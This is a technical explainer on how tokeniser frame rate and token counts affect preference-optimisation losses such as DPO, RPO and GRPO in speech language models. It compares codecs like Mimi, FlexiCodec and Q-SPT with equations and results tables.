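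Full-duplex dialogue poses a different problem because the stream isn't divided into replies that could each receive a reward. One way to handle this is block-wise aggregation, which divides the conversation into blocks of fixed duration, combines the tokens within each block, and then combines the blocks. In Moshi, a two-second block has 25 text tokens and 200 audio tokens. If the loss averages within blocks and sums over them, a ten-second reply counts as five units and a twelve-second reply as six, whatever the token rate. Longer replies still count for more, but an interruption can lower the advantage of the block in which it happens without affecting the rest of the conversation.

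### What a text-only loss leaves out

A loss on unpadded text tokens barely distinguishes two readings of the same words, because the tokens match and only their audio context differs. Such a loss can train a model in what to say, but it can't directly train it to slow down, place a pause or stress a word.

Moshi is a partial exception because padding aligns its text stream with its audio. A word's position in the stream determines when Moshi says it, to the nearest 80 milliseconds, which is how Wu and colleagues' text-only loss could change replay length so much. But the text stream doesn't determine how sound fills the time between the start of one word and the start of the next, such as whether a vowel stretches or a pause follows it.

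The speech tokens can also change without appearing in the preference loss, because they share weights with the text. The near-zero cosine that Chen and colleagues measured doesn't rule this out. It means that a small step along the text gradient leaves the speech loss roughly unchanged on average, but the predictions behind that loss can still move. For a small change $\delta$ in the weights, the divergence of the speech predictions from the original model is approximately

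$$D_{\text{speech}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta,$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive those predictions are to each direction in the weights. The divergence is positive unless the step falls in a direction that doesn't affect speech at all.

When Wu and colleagues trained Moshi only on pairs that differed in their words, it became worse at handling silence from the user and occasionally produced noisy sounds, even though the loss covered only text. This happened despite a learning rate of just $5 \times 10^{-9}$ for the large network that both streams share. They describe these problems but did not measure how often they occurred.

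A supervised loss and a KL penalty can both constrain the speech tokens, but they affect timing differently. A KL penalty on speech tokens favours the original model's timing, while a supervised loss favours the timing of the example replies and will tend to slow the model down if those replies are slower than its own speech. Chen and colleagues' training objective includes both, with a KL coefficient of 0.01 for speech as well as text.

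## What changes when the tokeniser produces fewer frames per second?

At a lower frame rate, a preference loss sums fewer terms, unless the tokeniser offsets the reduction with more tokens per frame. With one codebook, ten seconds of speech take 500 tokens at 50 Hz and 125 at 12.5 Hz. However, the frame rate doesn't change how many seconds longer one reading is than another.

### How tokenisers reach 12.5 Hz and below

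Most low-rate tokenisers compute features at a higher rate and then compress them in time. Mimi and a similar codec, DualCodec, run at 12.5 Hz but learn linguistic content from speech models that produce 50 feature vectors per second. Both codecs average those vectors over time to match the lower rate, as Jo, Yun and colleagues explain in *LM-SPT* (2026). Averaging treats a steady vowel and a brief consonant alike, so it can blur the sounds that distinguish one word from another.

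Another codec, FlexiCodec, merges neighbouring 12.5 Hz frames when their features are similar enough. A long vowel or a silence can become one frame, while a quick run of consonants keeps several. The frame rate therefore varies within an utterance and averages 6.25 Hz or lower.

In *Q-SPT*, Yun, Yun and Kim (2026) replace both rules with learned queries. Each query attends to a window of features and produces one frame for every 160 milliseconds. To compare the three approaches, they measured the word error rate of speech reconstructed from the semantic tokens alone and from all eight token streams.

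| Codec | Frame rate | Compression | Errors, semantic only | Errors, all streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualCodec | 12.5 Hz | Averaging | 5.19% | 2.25% |
| DualCodec, adapted | 6.25 Hz | Averaging | 48.95% | 4.26% |
| FlexiCodec | 6.25 Hz on average | Merging similar frames | 4.58% | 2.68% |
| Q-SPT | 6.25 Hz | Learned queries | 4.29% | 2.52% |

Yun and colleagues adapted DualCodec themselves by changing its strides and retraining it, so a better 6.25 Hz version may be possible. In their version, the semantic tokens alone no longer reliably determine the words, so a preference loss limited to those tokens would be unlikely to correct pronunciation, however short the sequence.

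### Frames, tokens and bits

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2025) applied DPO in *Koel-TTS* to a model with what they call a low-frame-rate codec. It produces 21.5 frames per second with eight tokens per frame, one from each codebook, or 172 tokens per second. A single-codebook tokeniser at 50 Hz produces less than a third as many tokens, despite its higher frame rate.

| Tokens | Frame rate | Tokens per frame | Tokens per second | Bits per second |
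|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koel-TTS | 21.5 Hz | 8 | 172 | 1,890 |
| DualCodec | 12.5 Hz | 8 | 100 | 1,225 |
| Q-SPT | 6.25 Hz | 8 | 50 | 619 |
| Ye and colleagues, highest rate | 50 Hz | 1 | 50 | 600 |
| Ye and colleagues, best rate for answering questions | 4.17 Hz | 12 | 50 | 600 |

In the study that measured 3.32 text tokens per second of speech, Ye and colleagues varied the frame rate from 50 Hz down to 2.08 Hz, adding tokens to each frame to keep the bitrate at 600 bits per second. The token rate therefore stayed at 50 per second. At 4.17 Hz, the language model takes a twelfth as many steps as at 50 Hz, but a DPO loss over all its tokens would still have 500 terms for a ten-second utterance.

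Recognition tests show why the extra tokens were necessary. With 4,096 possible values per frame, recognition worsened sharply below 12.5 Hz. Increasing the number of values to about 262,000 helped only down to 6.25 Hz. With the bitrate fixed at 600 bits per second, the word error rate on clean recordings stayed between 2.39% and 3.90% at every frame rate.

Generating speech was harder than recognising it. The text-to-speech error rate rose as the frame rate fell, and it rose sharply once there were about as many speech frames as text tokens. At 4.17 Hz, the error rate was 1.83% with a small network that let the twelve tokens of a frame influence one another, and 10.17% without it. Question answering worked best at 4.17 and 6.25 Hz. Ye and colleagues kept the language model's own weights frozen and did no preference training, so the best frame rate for preference training could be different.

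A model can also take fewer steps by predicting several frames at once, with the tokeniser unchanged. In *FlexiSLM*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a dialogue model that predicts two 12.5 Hz tokens per step. The model takes 6.25 steps per second of speech, but a loss over its speech tokens still has 12.5 terms per second. In text-to-speech, it had an error rate of 2.70%, compared with 3.11% for a version that used FlexiCodec's merged frames at 6.25 Hz.

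### The effect on the margin

The next table applies the earlier decomposition of the DPO margin to a 10-second winner and a 12-second loser, with $\beta = 0.1$ and two single-codebook tokenisers.

| | 50 Hz | 12.5 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the winner | 500 | 125 |
| Tokens in the loser | 600 | 150 |
| Length gap in tokens | 100 | 25 |
| Length gap in seconds | 2 | 2 |
| Margin from a 0.01 difference in mean log-ratio | 0.55 | 0.14 |
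| Margin from the length gap, if log-ratios average −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Both parts of the margin shrink by a factor of four, so the length gap contributes 27% of the total at either rate. The pair saturates later at 12.5 Hz, but dividing $\beta$ by four at 50 Hz would have the same effect. A lower frame rate therefore doesn't make DPO less sensitive to relative differences in length.

As before, this assumes equal log-ratio shifts per token at both rates, whereas lossless merging would leave the margin unchanged.

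The token count has a different effect on Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO), which Hussain and colleagues also tested. RPO's loss is lowest when the margin equals a target, which is a multiple of the measured difference in quality, so training reduces the margin if it exceeds that target. With $\beta = 0.01$ and a target margin of 1, the two log-ratios have to differ by 100 nats. Over the 1,720 tokens of a ten-second Koel-TTS utterance, that averages 0.058 nats per token. If the loss covered only one of the eight codebooks, the average would be 0.47 nats per token.

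GRPO's clipping also acts on each token separately. With a clipping range of 0.2, the incentive to make a token more likely disappears once its log-probability has risen by 0.18 nats in one round of updates. For ten seconds of speech, this allows a total rise of about 91 nats at 50 Hz and 23 nats at 12.5 Hz. The same clipping range may therefore limit changes to an utterance's probability more tightly at the lower rate, depending on how much each token has to change.

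A lower token rate makes it easier to identify the decision that caused a problem only if it removes choices that don't matter, such as inaudible variations in sound. Otherwise, the error takes up the same share of the sequence. A mispronounced syllable of 200 milliseconds is 2% of a ten-second utterance, which is 10 tokens out of 500 at 50 tokens per second and about 2.5 out of 125 at 12.5 tokens per second.

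A lower frame rate can make a fault harder to locate. At 6.25 Hz, one frame may contain the end of one sound and the start of the next, so a mask on the faulty frame also affects a correct sound. In Q-SPT, each semantic token represents only 160 milliseconds but can draw on almost a second of preceding speech, so changing a token may affect more than the syllable at that position.

### Coarser steps in time

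One frame lasts 20 milliseconds at 50 Hz, 80 at 12.5 Hz and 160 at 6.25 Hz. At a fixed frame rate, the total length of an utterance can change only by whole frames. A token can still encode where within its frame a sound begins, so timing inside the utterance may be finer than one frame.

The coarser steps matter most for short replies. For a one-second reply, one extra frame adds 2% to the duration at 50 Hz and 8% at 12.5 Hz. A duration reward based on the group's median length would therefore drop by 0.08 for one extra frame at 12.5 Hz. In a group of eight short outputs, several may have the same length and get the same duration reward.

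Average durations can still drift gradually when the steps are coarse, because a model can produce the longer of two lengths more often. Suppose the model either continues or ends a pause at each frame, and pauses average 400 milliseconds. The chance of ending is then 5% per frame at 50 Hz or 20% at 12.5 Hz. If training lowers the log-odds of ending by 0.5 at every frame, the average pause grows to about 650 milliseconds at 50 Hz and 610 at 12.5 Hz. In this simplified example, the same shift in the predictions slows speech almost as much at 12.5 Hz as at 50 Hz.

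### Duration as a separate prediction

FlexiSLM generates FlexiCodec's variable-length frames, so it has to predict how long each one lasts. It predicts a code for the sound and, one position later, the number of 12.5 Hz frames the code covers. For example, one code with a length of 3 can represent a 240-millisecond vowel that would otherwise take three tokens.

A tokeniser can control its average frame rate by merging frames whose similarity exceeds a fixed threshold. Slow speech has longer stretches of similar sound, so some of its extra duration goes into larger length values instead of extra tokens. However, this makes the token count unpredictable. On one set of questions, a single threshold gave output rates from 3.91 to 10.61 Hz, so two ten-second replies could have 39 and 106 tokens.

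Li and colleagues instead give the model a target rate as an input. With a target of 6.25 Hz, actual rates on the same questions ranged only from 6.05 to 6.73 Hz. This makes the token count roughly proportional to duration again. A 10-second reading has about 62 codes and a 12-second reading has about 75, so the length gap returns.

The target rate also complicates DPO, because it is part of the prompt. If the winner and loser of a pair have different target rates, the prompt-only term in DPO's derivation no longer cancels exactly. Developers could avoid this by encoding both at the same rate.

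Li and colleagues measured the trained model's losses for predicting codes and lengths on 100 training samples. The next table shows these losses, their word error rates for text-to-speech, and a total obtained by multiplying the sum of the two losses by the number of frames in ten seconds.

| Output rate | Code loss | Length loss | Correct lengths | Total over 10 seconds | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
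| 12.5 Hz | 3.55 | 0 | 100% | 444 | 2.14% |
| 6.25 Hz | 3.58 | 0.68 | 29% | 266 | 2.87% |
| 5.0 Hz | 3.50 | 0.78 | 23% | 214 | 4.16% |
| 4.0 Hz | 3.59 | 0.93 | 19% | 181 | Not given |

At 12.5 Hz every frame has a length of 1, so the model has no lengths to predict. At lower rates, the length loss rises while the code loss hardly changes. Li and colleagues conclude that poor length prediction explains part of the decline in quality at very low rates. Code errors may also contribute, even with a nearly constant code loss, because each wrong code spoils a longer stretch of speech.

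The reported accuracy and loss for length prediction are hard to reconcile. If a model's confidence matches its accuracy and it's right 29% of the time, its loss should be at least $-\log 0.29$, or 1.24, but the reported loss is 0.68. The model may be poorly calibrated, or the two figures may cover different positions. Accuracy and loss both get worse as the frame rate falls, so the trend is more trustworthy than the individual values.

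The totals help test whether each token contributes equally at any frame rate. Lossless merging would have kept the total near 444 nats at 6.25 Hz, while a constant loss per frame would have halved it to 222. The actual total of 266 is closer to 222. At these averages, two extra seconds of speech lower the log-likelihood by about 89 nats at 12.5 Hz and 36 nats at 4.0 Hz. A training loss on raw log-likelihoods would therefore favour short outputs less strongly at the lower rate. DPO depends on log-ratios, which Li and colleagues did not measure and which may not follow the same pattern.

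Separate length tokens would let a preference loss adjust timing directly. If listeners preferred one rendering for its rhythm, developers could apply the loss to the length tokens alone. However, these tokens would also make it easy for durations to drift. If training raised the predicted length by an average of a tenth of a step per code, ten seconds of speech at 6.25 Hz would grow by half a second, even if the codes stayed the same.

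Changing the frame rate can alter the duration of replies even without preference training. When FlexiSLM's input ran at 12.5 Hz, its average reply lasted 15.2 seconds with output at 12.5 Hz and 18.0 seconds with output at 6.25 Hz. With input at 6.25 Hz, the averages were closer, at 15.7 and 16.2 seconds. Li and colleagues don't report word counts for these replies, so the longer ones may contain more words or slower speech. If an experiment introduced a new tokeniser and DPO at the same time, researchers could mistake such a change for an effect of DPO.

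### Continuous tokens

Some low-rate models predict a list of continuous numbers for each frame instead of using codebooks. Luo, Gu and Yao (2026) use 8 frames per second, with 768 numbers per frame, in *Stable Autoregressive Speech Generation with Low-Frame-Rate High-Dimensional Continuous Tokens*. They argue that small prediction errors accumulate because the model uses its own output as context, which can make loudness, timbre or speaking rate drift. With a lower frame rate, there are fewer steps over which these errors can accumulate.

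One minute of speech takes 480 steps at 8 Hz and 3,000 at 50 Hz. If each step had a 0.1% chance of a serious error, the chance of an error-free minute would be 62% at 8 Hz and 5% at 50 Hz. But each 8 Hz token covers 6.25 times as much speech, and if its risk of error rose in proportion, the chance of an error-free minute at 8 Hz would also be 5%. The advantage of the lower rate therefore depends on making these larger tokens easy to predict, which is one of the things Luo and colleagues designed their codec to do. They do no preference training, so it can't be the cause of any drift in speaking rate in their system.

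Models of this kind usually generate each token by gradually removing noise, so DPO has to work with prediction errors, as it does for Voxtral's acoustic tokens. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Speech Autoregressive Diffusion Models*, apply this approach to a model whose speech tokens are all continuous. Let $e_\theta$ be the policy's squared error on a token at a random noise level, divided by the token's 256 dimensions, and let $e_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference model's error. Their margin is

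$$m = \beta\left[\frac{1}{N_w}\sum_{i=1}^{N_w}\big(e_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i}) - e_\theta(y_{w,i})\big) - \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{i=1}^{N_l}\big(e_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i}) - e_\theta(y_{l,i})\big)\right].$$

It grows when the policy becomes better at predicting the winner than the loser, relative to the reference model.

The derivation first assumes that every output has the same number of tokens, $N$. This puts a factor of $N$ in front of the difference, which the derivation absorbs into $\beta$. For outputs of different lengths, it then averages the errors over each output separately, giving a form of length-normalised DPO. The objective has no term for the decision to stop, so it can change when the model stops only indirectly.

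Because the errors are averages, $\beta$ has to be large. Liu and colleagues tried values from 200 to 6,400. When they trained for accuracy on long, repetitive Chinese sentences, values of 400 or less increased the error rate within 300 steps, and 6,400 made training very slow. The best setting, 1,600, reduced the character error rate from 8.37% to 6.32%.

The second experiment aimed for more varied pitch and used a $\beta$ of 200. The variance of pitch doubled and the word error rate fell from 5.17% to 3.73%, although listeners who had a preference more often found the original model's speech more natural. Both experiments used the same model and frame rate, but the chosen values of $\beta$ differ by a factor of eight, so a formula based only on the token rate could not have predicted both.

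In the pitch experiment, the prediction error rose for both winners and losers, much as DPO on discrete tokens often makes both less likely. Liu and colleagues don't report duration or speaking rate for either experiment.

### Comparing frame rates directly

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Autoregressive Speech Synthesis with Dynamic Chunk-wise Prediction Policy*, compared 50 Hz and 25 Hz versions of the same kind of tokeniser. Their text-to-speech models can predict several tokens per step, so the researchers could compare the two rates at the same duration per step. For instance, two 50 Hz tokens cover 40 milliseconds, as does one 25 Hz token.

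At equal time spans, the 50 Hz models consistently made fewer word errors than the models with coarser tokens. Predicting two 50 Hz tokens per step instead of one lowered the error rate from 2.31% to 2.02%, so taking fewer steps did help these models.

The paper also uses a GRPO-based method, but only to train a small network that chooses how many tokens to predict at each step. It therefore doesn't test how frame rate affects a preference loss on the speech tokens themselves.

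None of the studies discussed here varies the frame rate while keeping the data, the model and the preference loss fixed. Tian and colleagues used DPO at 50 Hz, Hussain and colleagues at 21.5 Hz and Voxtral TTS at 12.5 Hz, but with different codecs, data and training settings, so differences between their results can't be attributed to frame rate. FlexiSLM would suit a controlled comparison because one model can already run at any average rate from 4 to 12.5 Hz, but the FlexiSLM paper lists preference optimisation as unexplored.
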